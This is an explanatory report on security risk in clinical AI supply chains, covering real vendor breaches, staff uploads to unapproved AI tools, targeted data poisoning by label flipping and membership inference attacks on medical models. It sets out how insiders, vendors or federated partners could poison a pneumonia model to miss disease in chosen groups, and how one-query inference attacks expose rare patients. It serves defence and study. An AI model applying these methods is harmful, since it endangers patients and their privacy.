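# Third-party security risk in clinical AI: stolen data, poisoned training sets and attacks on particular patient groups

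## Clinical AI, its suppliers and the two kinds of attack

Clinical AI is software that learns from health data and informs diagnosis, treatment, triage, documentation or the allocation of care. In 2024, 71% of American hospitals had predictive AI (models that estimate a patient's risk or likely course), according to ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology-policy office. Much of this software comes from outside suppliers. Of the hospitals that used it, 80% had a model from the company behind their electronic health record, 52% had one from another developer and 50% had built one themselves, according to TechTarget's *Hospital adoption of EHR integrated predictive AI spikes*. The shares overlap because many hospitals run several models.

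A third party is any organisation outside the hospital that has access to the data or the model, such as a vendor, cloud host, labelling firm or partner hospital. Each is a place where someone could steal patient records or tamper with what the model learns. Tampering is hardest to notice when it makes the model fail for only one group of patients.

Hospitals often cannot see their whole supply chain. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of US hospitals, insurers and device makers, warns in its *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) that vendors have subcontractors, open-source components and suppliers of their own ("fourth parties"), and that many hospitals' vendor lists are incomplete or outdated.

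### One X-ray model, stage by stage

A model that flags possible pneumonia on chest X-rays can depend on the work of many organisations. For a 2018 contest, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) used X-rays that the US National Institutes of Health had published. It worked with a society of chest radiologists and the firm MD.ai to label the pneumonia cases, and used a data platform from Kaggle, a Google subsidiary. For *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024), Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues trained a pneumonia model on the resulting 26,684 images, starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, a public collection of everyday photographs. Five organisations had therefore contributed to the dataset before the researchers used it, and others had shaped the starting network. A commercial product goes through much the same stages, but with confidential records instead of public ones.

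The supply chain begins with the hospital's image archive and electronic health record. Hospital staff can read both, and usually so can the vendors who maintain them. A radiology technician can also add an image or correct a patient's details, because the job requires it. When the hospital supplies data to a developer, someone extracts the X-rays, removes the names and attaches each patient's age, sex and diagnosis. This creates a second copy, which the developer's staff can read or alter without accessing the original.

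Each X-ray is then labelled with the answer the model should learn to give, here "pneumonia" or "no finding". Radiologists may assign the labels, or a program may extract them from old written reports. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, notes in its glossary of AI terms that labelling doesn't change the data themselves. A false label therefore leaves no trace on the image. Labellers can view the X-rays and set the answer the model learns from each one. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that several labellers judge each case without seeing one another's decisions. This is meant to improve quality, but it also makes it harder for one dishonest labeller to decide a case alone.

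The developer then divides the labelled X-rays into a training set, a validation set and a test set. The model learns from the training set, and the developer uses the validation set to compare candidate versions and holds back the test set until the end to estimate how the finished model will do on new patients. Kulkarni and colleagues split the images 70%, 10% and 20%, and kept each patient's images within a single set. The FDA says "tuning data" where most researchers say "validation set", because in device regulation "validation" means evidence that a product meets the requirements of its intended use.

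The model contains millions of numbers, called weights, that together turn an image into a score between 0 and 1. The training program compares the scores for a batch of X-rays with their labels, shifts the weights slightly to narrow the gap, and repeats this with the next batch. Anyone who can read the file of weights can copy the model, and anyone who can edit the file can also change how the model scores images. The developer's engineers can read and change nearly everything at this stage, and a cloud provider that rents out the computers may have technical access too. Some hospitals train a model jointly through federated learning, in which each hospital keeps its records on site and sends model updates to a coordinator, who combines them. A hospital cannot see its partners' X-rays, but its updates change the weights they all use.

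The FDA wants developers to have no access to test data while they build the model, and generally wants that data to come from different clinical sites. In their experiments, Kulkarni and colleagues altered labels only in the training and validation sets. The test set stayed clean, so anyone who checked the model's results on it for each patient group could find the damage. An attacker who also reached the test labels could change them so that missed pneumonias counted as correct answers.

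After testing, the weights move to a server in the hospital, at the vendor or in a public cloud. Whoever runs the server can read every incoming X-ray and every score, and could copy or replace the weights. Even a "locked" model, which always gives the same output for the same input, changes when the vendor replaces it. The FDA can authorise a set of planned changes in advance, and the manufacturer may then release them without a new application. An attacker who altered one update could reach every hospital that installed it. Some hospitals do not know that they have a model to update. The Health Sector Coordinating Council describes medical devices that gained AI through a firmware update without an AI risk assessment. It advises hospitals to try updates in a test environment first and to keep a way to restore the previous version.

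Finally, a radiologist sees the flag beside the image and writes a report, which goes into the archive. If the vendor later retrains the model on those reports, the process repeats. Anyone who can submit X-rays can also query the model and collect its outputs.

### Counting the errors

The model produces a score, and the hospital or vendor chooses a threshold above which the score counts as a flag. Suppose that a test on 1,000 X-rays gives these invented counts:

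| Age group | With pneumonia | Flagged | Missed | Without pneumonia | Cleared | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| 20 and over | 90 | 75 | 15 | 810 | 729 | 81 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 20 | 900 | 810 | 90 |

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of patients with the disease whom the model classifies as disease-free. For all patients combined, it is 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false omission rate (FOR) is the share of patients classified as disease-free who actually have the disease. Here it is 20 out of 830 (20 + 810), or 2.4%. A patient with pneumonia cares about the FNR, while a doctor about to send someone home on a clear result cares about the FOR, which also depends on how common the disease is.

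Among patients under 20, the model misses 5 of 10 pneumonias, a false negative rate (FNR) of 50%, and 5 of its 86 negative results are wrong, a false omission rate (FOR) of 5.8%. Among older patients, the rates are 17% and 2.0%. The model is right on 890 of the 1,000 X-rays overall, so a buyer who sees only "89% accurate" has no reason to suspect that it misses half of the pneumonias in patients under 20. However, with only ten sick patients in that group, a single case moves the FNR by ten percentage points. Kulkarni and colleagues left patients over 80 out of their main results because there were too few of them.

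AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random patient without it. It does not depend on a threshold. If three patients with pneumonia score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two without it score 0.5 and 0.2, the patient with pneumonia scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

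AUC is a weak check for differences between groups. If every young patient's score fell by the same amount, the ranking of sick and healthy patients within that group would stay the same, and so would the group's AUC, but more sick patients would fall below the threshold. Kulkarni and colleagues treat AUC as a general indicator because a clinic acts on a yes or a no. To measure missed disease, they choose the threshold that maximizes Youden's J statistic, which is the share of sick patients flagged minus the share of healthy patients flagged.

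### Why a model can fail one group

An FNR of 50% in the young is not enough to identify the cause. The training set may have held too few young patients, in which case its records are correct but unrepresentative. The FDA warns that performance can suffer in a population that the data under-represent. If the test set has the same gap, testing will not reveal the problem. Kulkarni and colleagues also tested their models on two large public collections, with 191,023 and 230,711 usable X-rays, and neither contains children. A developer whose model scored very well on both would still not know how it performs in a children's ward.

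Accidental faults are another cause. The FDA gives the example of a dataset in which every diseased patient went through the same scanner, or photographs of melanoma include a ruler, so the model learns to recognise the scanner or the ruler. A hospital that images its sickest adults on one machine and its children on another could produce a model that associates pneumonia with the adult machine. A labelling program that misreads the wording of paediatric reports would do similar harm. If the test data contain the same flaw, the model will look accurate.

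Data poisoning means adding or changing training data so that the resulting model behaves as an attacker wants. In its simplest form, label flipping, the attacker leaves the X-ray unchanged but changes its label from "pneumonia" to "no finding", perhaps only for patients under 20. The training process still runs normally, but the model learns from false labels.

The right fix depends on the cause. More records from young patients will fix a shortage of data, and careful cleaning will fix accidental errors, but neither fix will last long if someone with continuing access keeps changing labels. A hospital may also never look for that person. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) argues that staff could attribute a deliberate failure to health disparities they already know about, and so delay an investigation.

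### Reading and changing

In an attack on confidentiality, the attacker reads or copies something that should stay private, such as patient records or the model itself. A thief can copy the model as a file or imitate it by collecting enough of its answers. In an attack on integrity, the attacker changes the data or the model to produce wrong answers. Examples include poisoning the training data, editing the model's weights and altering an X-ray on its way to a finished model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, uses the word "privacy" for confidentiality and adds a further goal, availability, where the attacker cuts users off from the system. The FDA's draft guidance covers both kinds of attack, with threats that include poisoning, evasion, data leakage and model theft, according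 to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*.

Stolen data can help an attacker plan later tampering, because targeting one patient group takes knowledge of that group. Someone who wants a pneumonia model to miss disease in one group needs to know that the group is in the data, how large it is and how often its members are labelled as having pneumonia. Stolen records contain all of this. They also show how staff fill in the fields, what the images look like and how often radiologists disagree, which helps an attacker make false entries that resemble the usual errors and are harder to detect. Such errors are common in chest X-ray labels, and Kulkarni and colleagues list clinical bias, automatic labelling tools and disagreement between physicians among their sources. Deleting the age and sex columns gives only limited protection, because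 earlier researchers they cite built models that predict a patient's demographics from the image with high accuracy.

Vassilev and colleagues note that read access can be crucial even for an attacker who cannot alter data, code or weights, because stronger attacks rely on knowledge of the system. A "black-box" attacker can do little more than send queries, while a "white-box" attacker knows the training data and the model's design and settings. Much research assumes a "grey-box" attacker between the two, who holds data distributed like the training data. A stolen hospital archive could provide such data.

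A thief who copies ten thousand X-rays endangers the model only if the thief, or someone who buys the copy, also gains write access to the training data, the labels or the weights. An attacker does not always need to steal data. A labeller, for example, already has write access and much of the knowledge needed for an attack. After a breach, it therefore makes sense to check whether the intruder also had write access, and to whose data.

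### Who could attack, and with what access

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities an attacker may have: control of the training data, the labels, the model, the source code and the inputs to the finished model, and the ability to send queries. The four attackers described below start with very different sets of these capabilities.

An outside criminal starts with no access, or can only query the model if it has a public interface. After breaking in through a stolen account, the criminal has the same access as that account. A records clerk's password may give access only to patient files, while a vendor engineer's may give access to the model's weights.

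A vendor insider works for the developer, the host or the labelling firm. Depending on the job, this person can read training data from many hospitals, change labels or code, or slip an altered model into an update. Vendor insiders stand out because they can affect many institutions at once. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that tampering with a widely used medical foundation model (a large general model that others adapt) could affect 50 to 200 institutions. They offer this figure, which comes from a hypothetical scenario, as a projection for planning, and it is not based on a documented incident.

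A hospital insider has narrower access but doesn't need to break in. Abtahi and colleagues list radiology technicians, pathology staff, documentation staff, data analysts and research coordinators, who can all add to the data being collected as part of their ordinary work. They assume that these insiders cannot access the model's code, the training computers or the deployed system. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, someone with access to the image archive still causes harm by adding altered X-rays during routine collection. The pneumonia model retrains on them and begins to miss disease in chosen demographic groups. The motives they consider include money, sabotage, rivalry between health systems and hostility to a particular population.

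A dishonest partner is a hospital or research group in a joint training project. It controls its own records and the updates it sends but cannot inspect anyone else's data. The partner's management may be honest, since an intruder who controls its systems has the same powers. Abtahi and colleagues model one compromised site among 20 to 50. The source of a bad update is hard to trace because the privacy rule that protects patients also prevents the other sites from inspecting the compromised site's records.

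## How weak security at vendors and hospitals lets attackers in

HIPAA, the US federal health-privacy law, requires hospitals and insurers to report health data breaches at their own sites and at their vendors. It calls vendors that handle patient information "business associates". The HHS Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the law within the US health department, publicly lists every reported breach that affects at least 500 people.

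Across all industries, only 24% of breach notices in the first half of 2026 included the method of attack, according to *The Weekly Breach Breakdown*, a podcast from the non-profit Identity Theft Resource Center. So outsiders often have to work out which safeguard failed from what the company fixed afterwards.

### A breached vendor

Xsolis, a Tennessee company, sells hospitals AI software for utilisation management, which means checking whether a patient's admission or treatment meets the rules for payment. On 20 January 2026 it suffered a targeted phishing attack, in which a deceptive message tricks someone into giving an attacker access. According to Xsolis (2026), an intruder got into part of its systems and took "a limited number of files" before the company noticed on 22 January and cut off access. The company told the Office for Civil Rights that 1,396,519 people were affected.

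The files involved in the Xsolis breach may have held names, addresses, dates of birth, Social Security numbers, insurance details and treatment information. For Legacy Health's patients, the data may also have included diagnoses, treatment dates and medical record numbers, according to the hospital group's *Notice of Xsolis Phishing Attack* (2026). More than 600 hospitals and other organisations use the Xsolis platform, according to TechRepublic's *Healthcare Vendor Xsolis Reports Breach Affecting 1.4M People*. At least four health systems, including the Mayo Clinic, have confirmed that the breach affected their patients.

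Xsolis has not explained why the phishing worked. In its letter to patients, *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), Xsolis says it responded by resetting all users' passwords, increasing monitoring, tightening how it manages credentials and completing "the rollout of updated security measures". The last item suggests that a planned upgrade was unfinished when the attack happened, although companies make changes like these after almost any breach. Xsolis described which data the intruder may have accessed but did not say whether the intruder could also have changed records or software.

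Unlimited Technology Systems, which makes scheduling and billing software for medical practices, had a larger breach that affected 3,803,750 people. An intruder copied data from one of its data centres between 5 and 10 October 2025, and the company did not notice until 19 October, nine days after the copying ended (Rosanes, 2026, *Health tech vendor breach hits 3.8 million patients' benefits data*).

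The thief took diagnoses, dates of service, insurance claims, Social Security numbers and scanned identity cards from Unlimited, which holds no medical scans or complete medical records. The company works with more than 4,500 oncology offices, so an attacker could use its claims data to learn how common particular cancers are among a clinic's patients and how staff code them. Again, the public accounts describe only the copying of data.

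Attackers can also steal a hospital's records from a vendor it no longer uses. Baylor Scott & White had previously used Oracle Health, formerly Cerner, at one of its hospitals. An intruder who had entered old Cerner systems by 22 January 2025 still obtained data on its patients. The old data remained on systems that an outsider could reach. Changes to such an archive would not affect current care, but they could affect a model later trained on it.

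Hospitals can wait months to learn about a breach or which patients it affected. Cerner told another client about the same intrusion on 29 September 2025, eight months after it began, according to WMCHealth's *Notice of Vendor Incident* (2026). Cerner attributed the delay to a request from law enforcement. One of Unlimited's clients received its list of affected patients on 20 May 2026, more than seven months after the theft, according to cCARE's *Notice of Vendor Incident*.

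The regulator's list shows similar security gaps at MCBS, a medical billing firm, and Centers Lab NJ, which runs diagnostic tests for hospitals. Both lost data to extortion groups, according to The HIPAA Journal's *June 2026 Healthcare Data Breach Report* (2026).

| Company | Known access or copying | Report to the regulator | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 5–10 October 2025 | 21 July 2026 | 3,803,750 |
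| Xsolis | 20–22 January 2026 | 5 June 2026 | 1,396,519 |
| MCBS | Four days in September 2025 | 26 June 2026 | 1,261,464 |
| Centers Lab NJ | Five days in August 2025 | 18 June 2026 | 542,377 |

When data is stolen, the delay gives criminals time to use it before patients can protect themselves. If an intruder had also altered records or software, hospitals could have kept relying on them for months.

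### Connected applications

Many companies keep business records in applications that another firm hosts, and connect those applications to one another. A connection usually has permission to fetch data until someone cancels it. An attacker who persuades an employee to approve a connection, or to give up a login, can download records without breaking into the company's own servers.

On 8 June 2026 the heart-monitor maker iRhythm noticed unauthorised activity in "third-party-hosted business applications". The next day, someone who claimed to have patient data demanded payment from the company. According to iRhythm's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, the attacker used social engineering (manipulating people instead of defeating software). The company did not name the applications or say what the attacker persuaded anyone to do. The HIPAA Journal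 (2026) first reported more than 368,000 people affected in Texas and South Carolina, and later a total of 8.2 million.

iRhythm confirmed that data had left the applications. It also said that the incident did not involve its clinical or medical device systems or its connections to customers. If that holds, the attacker could copy patient data but had no route to the monitors. The investigation was still under way when the company filed, so this was an early finding. It does show how much depends on keeping business software apart from the systems that doctors rely on.

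### Stolen credentials and misplaced permissions

The harm a stolen login can do depends on the account. Michigan Medicine used multifactor authentication, which makes users confirm each login by a second means, but on 30 July 2024 an employee mistakenly approved a login prompt they had not requested, which gave an attacker access to their email account. The hospital could not rule out theft and treated every email in the account as compromised.

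An intruder who gets into an employee's email account can write to colleagues and suppliers in the employee's name, and a request for wider access looks more convincing when it comes from a real address. The intruder would need such access to relabel X-rays, which can't be done from an email account.

A remote-access account can be more dangerous because it puts the intruder inside the hospital's network. The HIPAA Journal reported that an attacker used an employee's remote-access account to steal data on 12,000 people from All About Women's Care, a Colorado provider. What an intruder can do depends on which internal systems accept the account and whether it can edit records there or only view them.

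Sometimes a hospital or insurer itself gives access to the wrong people. Employees of Meridian Health Plan of Illinois failed to check properly who was entitled to a portal account and gave access to some healthcare providers who should not have had it, which exposed data on 21,027 people. The portal is used to manage patient information and process claims, so the providers may have been able to change entries as well as read them, though the HIPAA Journal reported no changes.

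### Subcontractors and record exchanges

Aesto Health moves and stores old medical records for healthcare providers, and rents some of its computing infrastructure from Amazon Web Services. It detected an intrusion into part of that infrastructure around 18 December 2025. The breach affected more than 9.5 million people, according to ThaiCERT's *Aesto Health Reports Data Breach Affecting Health Information* (2026). Providers that hired Aesto were also relying on Amazon, which they may not have assessed.

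Cloud customers set their own passwords and permissions, and an attacker who obtains those does not need a flaw in the cloud service, so the breach at Aesto was not necessarily Amazon's fault. An account that administers cloud storage can often overwrite files as well as copy them. ThaiCERT describes access to Aesto's infrastructure and exposure of data, but does not mention altered records.

Health information exchanges also link many organizations, letting a provider request the records that others hold on a patient. They depend on the requester really being involved in that patient's care. University of Michigan Health-Sparrow's *Notice of Unauthorized Patient Data Access* concerns third-party companies that obtained the records of about 186 patients through an exchange. The hospital's own passwords and servers could have worked as intended, because the weak point was the check on who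 was requesting the records and why.

### Unapproved AI tools

Staff can also expose patient data with no attacker involved. In October 2026, Johns Hopkins alerted 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded their data to an AI tool the institution had not approved (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*). The patients had been treated at its Bayview Medical Center (Colon, 2026, *Johns Hopkins data exposure caused by employee using unauthorized AI tool*).

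The upload was a spreadsheet of admissions and treatments between May and September 2026. It may have included names, medical record numbers, departments and medications, according to *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026), a local news report. The hospital told the employee to delete the file and the conversation, and asked the AI company to delete the data.

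On 25 May 2026, a member of the research staff at Loma Linda University Health mistakenly uploaded a patient file to an outside AI platform, although an ethics board had approved the study. The file may have contained medical record numbers, dates of birth and some orthopaedic information (Loma Linda University Health, 2026).

Staff at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York entered radiology data into AI tools between 10 and 20 June 2026, against internal policy. The institution found out on 6 September, eleven weeks after the last upload. *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, 2026) describes the incident as part of AI research. The data included record numbers, examination times and clinical details such as diagnoses, but no names. Anyone who had the hospital's records could match the record numbers to patients.

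These details of the Weill Cornell case come from 葉 (2026), in *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料*, a Taiwanese summary of US reporting. The summary also describes a worker at a Washington State mental health facility who repeatedly used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries, with patients' names, diagnoses and medications. That facility notified the families of 12 patients, and a similar incident at a state hospital affected four more. Far fewer patients were affected than in the Xsolis case, but the habit seems widespread. In a HIPAA Journal survey that 葉 cites, 40% of hospital employees had seen colleagues use unapproved AI tools and 20% admitted using them.

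USA Health, an Alabama health system, forbids staff to upload patient data to an AI service unless the provider has signed a business associate agreement, the contract HIPAA requires of vendors. It also blocks uploads that appear to contain patient information, but only on machines it owns, so an employee can get around the block by using a personal phone.

An upload gives the AI company a copy of the data but no power to change the hospital's records. However, if a worker pastes the tool's summary into a patient's chart, any error in it enters the record under the worker's name. Deleting a conversation would not remove its contents from a model that had already trained on them.

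### Insiders who may already write

Clerks, technicians and labellers can tamper with data without stealing a password, because changing data is part of their job. The hospital or vendor cannot remove their access without stopping the work, so it needs another safeguard, such as a log of each change.

Breach statistics are a poor guide to how often insiders abuse these rights. The ITRC counted 21 cases of insider wrongdoing across all industries in the first half of 2026, a sevenfold increase but still a small number. The HIPAA Journal counted 66 large US health breaches in June, 11 of them under "unauthorized access/disclosure", a category that includes both malicious acts and mistakes such as Meridian's. Individual entries may not separate the two. For example, the Chickasaw Nation Department of Health reported unauthorised access or disclosure involving the electronic records of 1,607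 people, and the regulator's entry does not show who was responsible or why.

A labeller who deliberately marked 200 pneumonias as "no finding" might not appear in these figures, because the labeller was allowed to open every image and no data left the building.

### What the 43% figure counts

Business associates were involved in 43% of the large US health breaches reported in the first half of 2026, according to The HIPAA Journal's analysis of the regulator's list, cited in *Vendors caused most of June's biggest health data breaches* (Rosanes, 2026). Their average share was 20% for 2009 to 2017 and 34% from 2018 onwards.

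A peer-reviewed study, *Who Holds the Risk?* (Ignatovski, 2026), found the same trend across all 6,612 breaches on the list from October 2009 to December 2025. Business associates were involved in 22.1% of breaches up to 2013 and 36.6% from 2020 on. The HIPAA Journal's 43% covers only six months, and the journal may have sorted cases differently. A real rise may therefore not explain the whole gap between 36.6% and 43%, but the growth in vendors' share since 2009 is well supported.

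The figure covers business associates in general, not AI vendors specifically. A business associate is any outside firm that handles patient information for a hospital or insurer, and the regulator's list includes billing companies and a law firm. The figure also doesn't show that the vendor was at fault each time, because Ignatovski counted a breach if a business associate reported it or if the report flagged business associate involvement.

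Those flags miss some cases. The home-care company Elara Caring reported a breach affecting 22,172 people, and its entry is marked as involving no business associate, but The HIPAA Journal traced the hack to an outside vendor. The journal sorts breaches by where they happened to try to correct for this. Doing so can change the counts substantially, since business associates themselves filed only 14 of June's 66 reports.

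Other third parties fall outside the definition. Centers Lab NJ tests samples for hospitals, but the regulator lists it as a healthcare provider with no business associate involved. An AI platform without a signed agreement with a hospital is not normally its business associate either, so an upload like the one at Johns Hopkins would probably count as the hospital's own breach. The Washington State cases, which involved 12 and four patients, are too small for the public list. The list can also overcount vendor breaches, because several hospitals may each report the same intrusion.

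Vendors were involved in 29.5% of the breaches in Ignatovski's study, but those breaches accounted for 44.8% of the people affected. Of the breaches that involved a vendor, 12.4% affected at least 100,000 people, compared with 8.2% of the others. A vendor with hundreds of clients holds all their patients' data in one place, so a single breach can expose many people.

### Why stealing data is different from changing it

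Most computer systems grant permission to read data separately from permission to change it, so an analyst's account may be able to view a million records but not edit them. Thieves also often take exports, backups or claims files, which are copies, so editing them doesn't change the hospital's own data.

An intruder who can edit data can affect a model only if the developer trains on the altered data or the model uses them when it produces an answer. Changing a patient's address in a billing system would do nothing to a pneumonia model trained on X-rays and their labels. Changing the labels would affect the model, but only once the developer retrained it on them.

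An attacker can both copy and change files when the stolen account belongs to someone whose job is to edit records or labels, or to an administrator who controls the whole server. The same is true in ransomware attacks, where criminals encrypt an organisation's files, which overwrites them, and demand money to unlock them. In June, The HIPAA Journal listed ransomware attacks with confirmed data theft at the Texas Hearing Institute, affecting 29,774 people, and at the City of Middletown in Ohio, affecting 20,608.

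The access that lets a criminal encrypt an organisation's files can also let an attacker poison its models. Unlike a criminal who wants a ransom and has to announce the attack, someone poisoning a model needs the changes to go unnoticed. An organisation that restores encrypted files from a backup therefore has good reason to check that nobody altered the backup, or the labels and model files stored next to it, before the encryption began.

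### Has anyone poisoned a clinical model outside the laboratory?

These incidents involved theft, extortion, careless uploads and badly managed access. None is a documented case of someone deliberately poisoning a clinical model in use, and none involved tampering aimed at a particular patient group. This doesn't rule out the possibility that someone has poisoned a model elsewhere.

The nearest case is a lawsuit about false entries in patient records. The records company Epic and four healthcare organisations have accused Health Gorilla, which runs a health data network, of letting other companies take and sell nearly 300,000 patient records (MedCity News, 2026). The plaintiffs say that these companies invented healthcare providers, with websites and provider numbers, to make their requests for records look like they were for treatment. One defendant, RavillaMed, allegedly posed as a treating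 provider while selling records, according to Health Data Management's *Charges fly as Epic files legal complaint against Health Gorilla*.

The plaintiffs also allege that the defendants put "junk data" into patients' records to make it look as though they were providing care. Health Gorilla denies the allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case. The company told HealthLeaders that the suit is part of an effort by Epic to deter competitors, and that it had cooperated with investigations into some of the network's participants.

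If the allegation is true, outsiders wrote false clinical data into real records through an exchange built for sharing them. Their aim would have been to hide the sale of records, not to target a model or patient group. A model later trained on those records could still learn from the false entries, regardless of why they were added.

Breach reports are also a poor way to find data poisoning. For substance-use treatment records, the HHS Office for Civil Rights defines a breach as improper "acquisition, access, use, or disclosure" that compromises a record's security or privacy, and HIPAA's general rule uses the same four terms. Neither definition lists alteration. If a hacker broke in and changed diagnoses, the hospital would probably report the break-in, and the public entry would list it as a "Hacking/IT Incident" whether or not anyone had checked the diagnoses.

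## What a trained model gives away about its patients

An attacker can learn something about a hospital's patients from a trained model without stealing any records. The model behaves slightly differently on the records it was trained on, and anyone who can query it may be able to detect the difference. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has some data about a person, such as an X-ray, and uses the model's outputs to work out whether that person's data was used in training. Models that generate text or patient histories can also reproduce memorised parts of their training data.

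The evidence for all of this comes from the laboratory. The researchers worked mostly with public research datasets and attacked no hospital's working system.

### How the attack tests one record

Suppose an attacker has a patient's chest X-ray and can query a pneumonia model, which gives the X-ray a score of 96%. That score alone doesn't show whether the model trained on the X-ray, because the pneumonia may be obvious. The attacker needs to know how a similar model would score the X-ray without having trained on it, so they train or download reference models for comparison. If models that trained without the X-ray usually give it about 90%, and models that trained on it give it about 96%, the target model probably trained on it too. The scores differ because training adjusts a model's weights to fit its training records, and some of that fit is specific to those records.

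The strongest attacks turn this comparison into a statistical test. They ask how likely the observed score would be if the record had been in the training set, how likely it would be if it had not, and which is larger. Researchers first convert each score p into ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches out the values near 0 and 1 so that they roughly follow a bell curve. The exposure of one record is then:

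AUC = Φ((μ1 − μ0)/√(σ0² + σ1²))

Here μ1 is the average converted score from models that trained on the record, and μ0 is the average from models that did not. The standard deviations σ1 and σ0 measure how much each set of scores varies from model to model. Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The result is the probability that a randomly chosen model trained on the record scores it higher than a randomly chosen model trained without it, so 0.5 means the attacker does no better than guessing.

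If both spreads equal 1, the bottom of the fraction is √2, or about 1.41. A gap of 1 between the averages then gives Φ(0.71), or about 0.76, and a gap of 3 gives Φ(2.12), or about 0.98. In ordinary scores, a gap of 1 is like a rise from 90% to 96%, and a gap of 3 is like a rise from 90% to more than 99%. Variation between models protects the patient because it lowers the result. With both spreads at 2, a gap of 3 gives about 0.86 instead of 0.98.

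### The few patients that an average hides

Researchers used to report one AUC for all the records in a dataset. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) measured each patient's exposure separately in seven datasets of real clinical data.

| Dataset | Type of data | Records | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 224,313 | 64,539 |
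| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays | 377,110 | 65,379 |
| EMBED | Mammograms | 360,159 | 19,429 |
| FairVision | Eye scans | 28,542 | 28,542 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | Skin photographs | 16,523 | Unknown |
| PTB-XL | Electrocardiograms | 21,799 | 18,869 |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Emergency department records | 418,007 | 201,213 |

For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so any given patient's records were used to train about 100 models and left out of about 100. They then applied the formula to every record. In early trials they had split the data by record instead of by patient, which made patients with several similar images look safer than they were, because a model trained without one of a patient's X-rays had often been trained on another.

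Each patient's score was the highest among that patient's records, because an attacker who recognises one record has learned that the patient was in the training set. In all seven datasets a small number of patients were highly exposed, some with scores close to 1.0, while the overall AUC stayed close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. If one patient in 1,000 had a score of 1.0 and everyone else had 0.5, for example, the average would be only 0.5005.

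Careless training does not explain the result. Models leak more when they overfit, that is, when they fit their training records much better than new ones. The researchers took several steps to prevent overfitting, and their models diagnosed nearly as well as published ones.

Exposure grew with the size of the model. With the skin photographs, no patient reached an AUC of 0.95 on the smallest network, but 1 in 10,000 did on a larger one. On a vision transformer, a larger type of network, 1 in 1,000 did with images 64 pixels wide. Using images 128 pixels wide on the same network raised this to 1 in 10. The skin dataset has no patient identifiers, so the researchers counted each photograph as a separate patient. In CheXpert, exposure also rose with model size but stayed lower. The transformers diagnosed less well than the smaller networks there, so choosing one would have exposed more patients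 for no medical benefit.

An attacker may not have a patient's complete record. For the emergency data, Knolle and colleagues blanked out all but 20 of the 64 features, leaving age, sex, main complaints and vital signs, which they thought an attacker could realistically obtain. For the electrocardiograms, they kept only one of the twelve leads. The attack generally weakened, but some patients still had high scores.

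### An attack on two public X-ray models

The 200-model audit measures how exposed each patient is, but the auditors had advantages that most attackers lack, including the training data. To see what someone with fewer resources could do, the same researchers attacked two chest X-ray models from TorchXRayVision, a public library. One was trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR. Older versions of the attack need more than 100 reference models, but the researchers used a newer version that needs only one or two. Their single reference model came from the same library and was trained on a third collection of X-rays. They didn't have to train any models themselves, and an ordinary computer without a graphics processor would have been enough.

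Each model was tested on 25,000 images from CheXpert and 25,000 from MIMIC-CXR. The attack reached an AUC of 0.61 against the CheXpert model and 0.65 against the MIMIC-CXR model. These are averages over many images, and at these levels an attacker would often be wrong about a particular person.

One weakness of the test is that the images inside and outside each training set came from different hospitals. The attack may have worked partly by detecting a hospital's style of image instead of individual X-rays. Knolle and colleagues accept that their figures are not comparable with those from standard tests, but they point out that a real attacker would face the same kind of mismatch.

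In its basic form, the attack needs only one query to the target model, so it can look like normal use. Federated learning does not prevent it, because the attacker queries the finished model.

### Why rare patients are more exposed

The risk differed between patient groups. Knolle and colleagues compared the most exposed 1% of the emergency records with the whole dataset. Records from Black patients were 31% more common in the exposed group than in the dataset, and records from patients with cancer were 18% more common. Records from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were 126% more common. If Medicaid patients supplied 10% of all records, they would supply about 23% of the most exposed ones. Most patients in each group were still outside the exposed 1%.

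Some of the mammogram results were more extreme, with findings suspicious of cancer almost 13 times as common among the most exposed records as in the whole dataset, and images of extremely dense breasts more than eight times as common. The researchers had trained the models only to rate breast density and had never given them the tumour findings.

Rarity explains much of this. If a pneumonia model trains on thousands of ordinary X-rays of 60-year-olds, leaving one out changes almost nothing, because the model learns the same thing from the others. If the training set has only one X-ray of a patient with an unusual chest deformity, a model trained without it has seen nothing similar. Its score for that X-ray may be very different from the score of a model trained with it, so the gap μ1 − μ0 can be large. Learning unusual cases can also make a model more accurate on other rare patients, which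 is why Knolle and colleagues expect a trade-off between accuracy and privacy for rare diseases.

Patients in small groups tend to have fewer records similar to their own. Most of the large over-representations were in groups that supplied less than 20% of a dataset's records. But group size correlated only weakly to moderately with exposure, so it explains only part of the difference. Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, also found that more information leaked about minority groups in all their datasets. They tried several methods of making a model fairer between groups. Some reduced the privacy risk for particular groups, while others shifted it unevenly.

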